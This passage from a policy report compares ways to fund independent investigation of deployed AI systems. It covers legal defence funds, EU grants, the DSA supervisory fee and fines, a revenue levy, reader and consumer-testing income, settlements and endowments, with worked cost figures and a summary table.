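Journalists can also share the risk. Reporters Shield, founded in 2023, charges news organisations and other publishers of investigations a membership fee, and in return reviews their stories before publication and helps defend them against SLAPPs. A non-profit that publishes reports on chatbots might qualify, but an academic whose work appears only in journals probably would not.

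The Security Research Legal Defense Fund helps pay lawyers for people who face legal threats after looking for security flaws in good faith. It would suit a researcher who found a way to steal Quill's chat histories better than one who measured Quill's errors. Google provided some of the fund's first money, which could be awkward for someone facing a legal threat from Google.

Defence funds mostly pay for lawyers. They do not replace a lost grant or the weeks staff spend searching email for documents, and they may not pay damages if a member loses. If 100 organisations each paid $5,000 a year, the fund could cover responses to about 16 subpoenas at $30,000 each, but less than three weeks of Media Matters' legal fees. A shared fund could therefore handle ordinary threats, but it would need a large donor to defend a member against a determined company.

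Laws against strategic lawsuits against public participation (SLAPPs) can reduce defendants' legal costs. EU countries had until May 2026 to adopt rules that let courts dismiss clearly unfounded cross-border cases early and make the claimant pay the costs. Courts must also refuse to enforce abusive judgments from outside the EU against people and organisations based in the EU. A Paris non-profit that lost such a case in Texas could therefore protect the money in its European bank account, but not any money it held in the United States.

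## What could pay for this work over the long term?

Public grants are the largest source already available, but most of the EU's grants for this kind of work end within three years. A small levy on AI companies' revenue could raise enough and last longer, though legislators would have to pass it against the companies' wishes. An endowment would give investigators the most freedom, but it costs about 25 times the yearly budget it supports.

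Four things matter about any of these sources: how much money it could raise, whether investigators could count on it from year to year, how much say companies or governments would have over the work, and how likely anyone is to set it up.

### When the money stops

In 2023 AI Forensics' largest funder suddenly changed how it gave money. This critically strained the non-profit's plans, according to its *Annual Report 2023*, which does not name the funder. Open Society Foundations, Luminate and the Limelight Foundation filled the gap quickly enough for the work to continue, and the budget still grew by 50% that year. But this depended on three foundations having money available at the right time, and Open Society announced that summer that it would end much of its work within the EU.

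The Markup, an American non-profit newsroom that investigated algorithms, opened in 2020 after a $20 million gift from Craigslist founder Craig Newmark. In March 2024 it revealed that New York City's official chatbot was telling businesses they could do things that are illegal, such as taking a share of workers' tips. Weeks later CalMatters, a larger non-profit newsroom that covers California, took over The Markup. The Markup kept its name, and its reporters gained an employer with more kinds of income, but it had lasted only four years on its own despite the large founding gift.

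The Stanford Internet Observatory also closed, in 2024. Stanford said the founding grants were running out and denied that it had given in to the congressional inquiry and the lawsuits. The pressure and the lack of money probably both contributed, since it is hard to find a new donor for a research group that costs its university millions in legal fees.

A reserve of six months' spending would have bought any of these organisations time. Project grants seldom let them build one.

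### Public grants

The EU will have spent about €614 million between 2021 and 2027 on protecting democracy online, supporting journalism and enforcing its digital laws, according to an estimate in *The Case for Supporting Democratic Resilience* (Scott, 2026), a paper for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. Scott used Anthropic's Claude to compile the figures from public documents, then checked them, and warns that some are inexact.

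Very little of that money is meant for testing AI systems. About 39% goes to journalism and media, mostly as recurring support for broadcasters and newsrooms. Another €243 million comes from Horizon Europe, which funds research, and the Citizens, Equality, Rights and Values programme (CERV), which funds civil society. Of this, 84% goes to grants and contracts that last 12 to 36 months and cannot be renewed. Scott found that groups checking whether platforms obey EU law rely almost entirely on private foundations.

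Horizon grants are a poor fit for small investigative teams. Marc Faddoul of AI Forensics told Ströbele Romero that they typically require a consortium of ten or more organisations and a three-year plan, although nobody can predict what will need investigating that far ahead. He said hardly anyone had treated age verification as a priority two years earlier. The partners also have to split the money. One €5.7 million project, which built AI tools for verifying information, had 14 partners, so the average share was about €407,000 over three years. The consortium dissolved when the project ended in 2025, and many of the partners failed to win further funding for such work.

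Faddoul and Scott both object to three-year project grants. Faddoul wants shorter grants because three years is too long to fix the topic, and Scott wants longer ones because three years is too short a time to pay staff. Six years of core funding, with the topics left open, would satisfy both.

The EU already gives established organisations yearly operating grants without a full competition each time, through framework partnership agreements under CERV. Scott estimates that 15 to 20 digital rights groups receive a total of €15–21 million this way over three years, or roughly €350,000 a year each. That would pay four or five people at Lighthouse Reports' rate of €78,600 per person. But most of the agreements go to networks that work across the whole EU, so a group that investigates one country's welfare algorithms would struggle to get one.

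Scott also criticises how the funding is split between regions. Western European organisations receive €4.10 from Horizon, and €1.50 from CERV, for every €1 that goes to Central and Eastern Europe. But about 350 million of the EU's 450 million people live outside Central and Eastern Europe, a ratio of 3.5 to 1, so per person the Horizon gap is small and CERV favours the east. The Horizon figure also rests on only €19.1 million of grants. It is more concerning that western institutions led all five projects in that sample and so chose the research questions.

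The EU's next long-term budget, for 2028 to 2034, could provide more money. The Commission has proposed an €8.6 billion programme called AgoraEU, of which €3.6 billion would go to CERV's successor. The democracy strands that Scott counted take up 8.9% of CERV today. The same share of the €3.6 billion would be about €320 million, or €46 million a year, compared with about €20 million a year now. People who test AI would share that money with fact-checkers, election monitors and many others.

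Scott proposes grants for organisations that monitor the online world. The grants would last five to seven years, be renewable once and require no matching money. A renewed grant could sustain a team for up to 14 years. But the Commission's proposal reserves nothing for particular kinds of organisation, and Scott fears that even the framework agreements could disappear. Negotiations should conclude in 2027, according to the Global Disinformation Index's *The EU's Democratic Resilience Funding Gap* (2026). The Index helped to organise the workshops behind Scott's paper and does the kind of work the grants would fund.

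EU money also exposes investigators to politics. In late 2024 the Commission told environmental groups that they could no longer spend certain operating grants on lobbying EU institutions. An AI investigator could face a similar rule, and might find it awkward to accuse the Commission of enforcing the DSA too slowly while the Commission was funding it. Scott notes that officials increasingly describe work on disinformation as a security matter, and that funding has been moving from open competitions to closed contracts. A closed contract to track Russian propaganda would not help a team that counts how often a chatbot gives wrong polling dates.

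Politicians have less say over who gets money from national research councils, because panels of academics usually judge the applications. The councils can also commit for longer. In 2022 the Netherlands awarded about €21 million over ten years to AlgoSoc, a group of five universities studying how algorithms affect justice, health and the media. Monitoring needs commitments of that length, but universities lead such programmes, and academics earn promotion by publishing new findings, so few would want to run the same test every month for a decade. Governments can also cancel grants, as the United States did in 2025.

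The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has made smaller grants. Its £8.5 million programme on systemic safety, announced in 2024, offered up to £200,000 per project for research on society-wide problems such as deepfakes and AI failures in finance. The institute depends on AI companies' cooperation for its testing, so it may hesitate to fund an investigation into one of them.

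### The DSA's supervisory fee

The EU already makes the largest online services pay for their own supervision. Each year the Commission estimates the next year's supervision costs and divides them among the companies according to their services' average monthly users in the EU. No company pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide profit from the previous year. The fee raised €58.2 million in 2024 and €54.8 million in 2025.

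The table shows how the European Commission spent the money, using figures from its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2025)150* (2025) and *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026).

| Spending covered by the fee | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Commission staff | €12.6m | €21.2m |
| Outside contracts for research and technical support | €13.9m | €3.5m |
| European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency | €7.0m | €1.0m |
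| EU Intellectual Property Office | – | €5.0m |
| Preparing for researchers' access to data | €0.01m | €0.01m |
| Other, mostly IT | €12.2m | €11.9m |
| **Total** | **€45.8m** | **€42.6m** |

The €10,000 a year for preparing researchers' access does not include the application portal, which is counted under IT. Even so, the Commission spent about 500 times that amount on intellectual property advice in 2025.

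The Commission also hired more slowly than planned, and spent €15.7 million less in 2025 than it had collected for that year. This surplus is nearly twice the estimated $10 million (€8.7 million) spent each year on investigating deployed AI systems. Under the present rules, it will go toward the Commission's costs for 2027, which should lower the companies' fees.

Meta and TikTok challenged the fee, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set their fees for 2023. According to the court's press release, the Commission had put its method for counting users in those decisions, but the DSA required it to set the method in a delegated act, a more formal kind of rule. The court found nothing wrong with the duty to pay. It kept the fees in force until the Commission could correct the procedure, for at most 12 months after the judgments became final.

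The judges accepted that the Commission may use one method for all companies. But *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved* (Tar and Newman, 2025) reports that they did not decide whether it was fair for the Commission to rely on other firms' estimates of user numbers. Both cases went to appeal, and by March 2026 eleven cases about the fee were under way, including new ones from Amazon and Zalando. The companies have still paid, and the Commission had no overdue fees for 2025, so the income has been steadier than one would expect from the litigation.

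The larger weakness for AI is that the fee is capped at 0.05% of profit, so a company that makes a loss pays nothing. Catenaa's *Meta, TikTok win EU court fight over tech fees* (2025) reports the two companies' complaint that the method spares unprofitable platforms with many users. They have a point, since OpenAI made an operating loss of $21.6 billion in the first half of 2026 and may pay nothing towards the supervision of ChatGPT.

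### Redirecting fees and fines

In 2026 the European AI & Society Fund and Civitates proposed that the EU redistribute DSA fees and fines to give civil society the technical capacity to help enforce the law. The proposal appears in the Fund's *Closing the expertise gap*, which also recommends long-term money from the EU budget, public funds from national governments, and foundation grants for coalitions of technologists and campaigners. Together the two funders support more than 80 organisations, many of which stand to gain from these proposals. They also know how few European foundations pay for this work. Claudio Cesarano of Civitates adds that American hostility to Europe's technology laws may put other funders off.

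Fees and fines would work very differently as income. If the EU added 10% to its supervisory fee and gave the extra to investigators, they would receive €5.5 million a year at the 2025 level. Meta expected a fee of €11 million for 2024, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025), so its share of the increase would be €1.1 million. Meta earned $39.1 billion in 2023, which capped its fee at about €18 million, so it could have paid the increase without reaching the cap.

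The DSA allows the Commission to charge only for its own supervisory work, so the European Parliament and national governments would have to amend the law before the fee could pay for anyone else's. They may not want to. PYMNTS's *European Commission Has No Plans for Digital Markets Act Supervisory Fee* reports that the Commission does not plan to charge even an ordinary supervisory fee under that act, its other main law on large technology companies. It would be quicker for the Commission to buy more research from non-profits under the existing rules, but it would then choose the questions.

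Fines could bring in far more, but they are too unpredictable to budget for. The Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement Spotlight Spring 2025* (2025) puts the largest possible fine for Meta at more than €9 billion. By the end of 2025, the Commission had opened 19 formal proceedings but imposed only one fine, €120 million on X. X is contesting it in court, and the US government has announced that it will join the case on X's side, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. A non-profit that hired staff expecting money from that fine might have to let them go if X wins.

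Fines normally go into the general EU budget and reduce what member states pay in, so national governments would have to contribute more if fines funded this work instead. Investigators could also lose credibility. If AI Forensics' income had depended on the fine that its evidence helped to support, X's lawyers would have said the group was paid to find X guilty.

The EU could avoid both problems by investing a share of each fine in a common fund and giving only the returns to organisations chosen without regard to the case. Losing one case would then make little difference to anybody's salary. A tenth of X's fine, €12 million, would provide €480,000 a year at a 4% payout, enough for six people at Lighthouse's rate.

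### A levy on revenue

A levy on revenue would reach companies that make no profit. OpenAI took in $12.4 billion in the first half of 2026, or $24.8 billion a year at that rate. A levy of 0.05% on that would raise:

$24.8 billion × 0.0005 = $12.4 million a year

That is more than the estimated worldwide total for investigating deployed AI. Adding Anthropic, whose revenue is running at about $44 billion a year, would bring the sum to about $34 million. A single country or the EU could reasonably tax only sales to its own residents. If a quarter of the two companies' revenue came from the EU, an EU levy would raise about $9 million.

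The companies might pass the cost on to users. On a $20 monthly subscription, 0.05% is one cent. A much higher rate would need more thought, particularly for small developers, but a minimum threshold could exempt them.

Who chooses the recipients matters more. Ministers could deny funding to a group that investigated the government's own welfare algorithms, and companies could favour the gentlest critics.

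Betting companies in Britain used to fund gambling research and treatment through voluntary donations, mostly to a charity called GambleAware. Some gave very little, and many researchers distrusted money that the industry could withdraw. Since April 2025, a compulsory levy has taken between 0.1% and 1.1% of what licensed operators keep after paying out winnings. The government expected it to raise about £100 million a year, with 20% for research, 30% for prevention and 50% for treatment. UK Research and Innovation, the national research funding body, awards the research money, so neither the betting companies nor a minister picks the projects.

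An AI levy could copy that structure with a few changes. The gambling research money goes mainly to universities, whereas an AI fund would also need to support non-profits and newsrooms. It should pay for repeated tests as well as new discoveries, and make grants for at least five years. Averaging the levy over three years of revenue would protect investigators' funding from a sudden fall in sales.

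Parliament can still change the gambling levy's rate, and the government reviews how the money is divided, so the arrangement depends on continued political support. GambleAware decided to close once the levy took over its role, and charities that had relied on it had to apply elsewhere. If an AI levy were introduced, foundations might likewise conclude that they were no longer needed, even before the levy had paid its first grant.

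Any large fund would also tend to favour organisations that already know how to apply. *Who speaks and who is heard?*, by Correia de Carvalho and Griffin, draws on a workshop with 14 civil-society participants and 21 interviews about the DSA. Some groups could not afford to do research or travel to consultations, and others lacked connections in Brussels. The study is too small to establish how common these obstacles are, but they are plausible. A levy fund could set aside small grants with a short application form for newcomers, and pay to pair them with a technical partner.

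### Selling the work

AI Forensics received 18% of its 2023 budget from contracts for joint work and the other 82% from grants. Regulators sometimes bring it specific requests, and Faddoul says they do not always pay. The organisation takes on unpaid requests that fit its mission, but cannot do so systematically.

Contracts with regulators can be larger than foundation grants. In 2024 the Commission spent €13.9 million of the supervisory fee on ten outside contracts, an average of €1.4 million each, but the next year it spent only €3.5 million on nine. Non-profits also have to bid against consultancies and technology companies. Scott describes an €8 million tender for tools to check compliance with the AI Act that was open to civil society but practically required an engineering department.

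A regulator that pays for an investigation chooses the subject, and may keep the results secret while it builds a case. This work is useful, but it does not replace investigations that the regulator would rather not see. If these contracts made up 18% of its budget, an organisation would survive losing them all, though painfully, but at 60% it might start avoiding subjects that embarrassed its main customer.

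Readers are less likely to interfere. 404 Media, an American technology site that four journalists founded in 2023, relies largely on subscriptions and regularly investigates AI products. The German site netzpolitik.org, which published Faddoul's interview, relies mainly on readers' donations. A site would need 4,000 people paying €5 a month to cover the €240,000 cost of testing Quill on election questions every week for a year. Few people will pay for weekly reports that Quill's error rate is still 15%. People might pay for a site that runs the tests in the background and publishes a story when something changes, provided it has plenty of other stories.

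Consumer organisations have made repeated testing into a business. Stiftung Warentest, founded by the German government in 1964, buys products anonymously, accepts no advertising, and earns most of its income by selling magazines and online test results. Its American counterpart, Consumer Reports, founded in 1936, takes in more than $200 million a year, much of it from members. In 2025 Consumer Reports tested six AI voice-cloning products and found that four had no meaningful technical safeguard against copying someone's voice without consent.

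Consumer testing could pay for much of the scrutiny of popular AI products, but almost none of the scrutiny of governments' systems. Consumer testing organisations already have laboratories, lawyers, and readers who trust them, so adding chatbots to the products they test would cost much less than founding a new institution. A comparison of which assistant gives the best advice on tax or medicines would probably sell. But people pay for information that helps them choose, and nobody can choose a different welfare office. An applicant whom Amsterdam's fraud model wrongly flagged was also unlikely to have money for a subscription.

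### Settlements and endowments

Lawsuits occasionally produce money for research. When a US class action covers millions of people who have each lost very little, a court may approve a settlement that pays non-profits instead. Facebook agreed to pay $9.5 million to settle a privacy case about Beacon, a feature that told users' friends what they had bought. About $6.5 million went to a new online privacy foundation, whose three-person board included Facebook's director of public policy. An appeals court upheld the settlement in 2012. A better settlement would have barred the company from any role in governing the foundation.

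Under the 1998 tobacco settlement, cigarette companies paid to create a foundation, now called Truth Initiative, which invested much of the money and still campaigns against smoking. But US states received far larger sums and spent most of the money on things other than reducing smoking. If states ever reach a large settlement with an AI company, anyone who wants part of the money to fund independent testing will need to get that written into the settlement.

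An endowment turns a single payment like this into a permanent income. The capital it needs is the yearly budget divided by the share of the fund that it can safely pay out:

capital = yearly budget ÷ payout rate

Suppose a fund of €250 million earns 6% a year and inflation is 2%. It earns €15 million in the first year, pays out €10 million and keeps €5 million. The next year it holds €255 million and can pay out €10.2 million, which buys the same amount of work as before. Under these assumptions, the fund can keep paying out 4% a year. If it earned 5%, it could pay out only 3%, and a €10 million budget would require a fund of about €333 million.

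The table applies this to four real or estimated budgets. The second row is one year's share of the European AI & Society Fund's 14 renewed grants.

| Yearly budget | Capital at 3% | Capital at 4% | Capital at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| €240,000: weekly election tests of one chatbot | €8m | €6m | €4.8m |
| €900,000: the 14 renewed grants | €30m | €22.5m | €18m |
| €1.93m: AlgorithmWatch's grants in 2025 | €64m | €48m | €39m |
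| €8.7m: all investigation of deployed AI (estimate) | €290m | €218m | €174m |

Scott proposes an endowment of at least €500 million for democratic resilience, started by the EU budget and matched by member states and institutional investors. At 4%, it would pay out €20 million a year. An advisory board from EU institutions, foundations and civil society would govern it, outside the Commission's yearly budget process. The capital equals about 14% of the proposed budget for CERV's successor, so governments would have to give up substantial spending in the first years in return for stability later. They might also hesitate to contribute because they could never again threaten to withhold the money, though this is why the idea appeals to investigators.

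Permanent funding also has drawbacks for the public, because an organisation that never has to ask for money again can go on testing products that nobody uses. Reviews every five years, by outsiders with the power to move the money to another organisation, would guard against this.

A donor could also choose to spend the capital. If the fund earned 4% above inflation, €250 million could pay out €25 million a year in today's money for about 13 years, instead of €10 million a year for ever. AI systems are changing quickly and the institutions that oversee them are still young, so the next decade may matter more than the ones after it. A donor who believes that should prefer the larger annual payments. The choice is harder for a donor who expects every later generation of AI to need checking too, because the money would run out while the work was still needed.

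### The sources compared

| Source | Amount | Predictability | Independence | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU project grants | €243m over seven years, for a much wider field | 12–36 months, then a new competition | Commission sets the topics | Already exists |
| Longer EU grants from 2028 | Perhaps €46m a year for the wider field | Five to seven years, renewable once | Needs protection for critics of the Commission | Depends on talks due to end in 2027 |
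| Research councils | About €2m a year for AlgoSoc | Up to ten years | Strong where academics judge applications | Already exists, mainly for universities |
| 10% added to the DSA fee | €5.5m a year | Good, if the fee survives in court | Depends on who awards it | Needs a change to the DSA |
| 10% of DSA fines | €12m from the fine on X | Very poor unless invested | Recipients could seem to profit from convictions | Member states would lose money |
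| 0.05% levy on revenue | $12m a year from OpenAI's worldwide revenue | Good once in law | Good if a research council awards it | Needs a new law |
| Contracts with regulators | €3.5m–13.9m a year from the Commission, mostly open to companies too | Poor | Regulator chooses the question | Already exists |
| Readers | €60 a year from each at €5 a month | Fair | Strong | Works for sites with a broad audience |
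| Consumer testing | Large for established organisations | Good | Strong | Suits products that people choose for themselves |
| Settlements | Millions, occasionally far more | Very poor | Depends on who governs the money | Needs a successful lawsuit |
| Endowment | About 4% of the capital a year | Best | Strongest, if donors give up control | Needs 25 times the yearly budget at the start |
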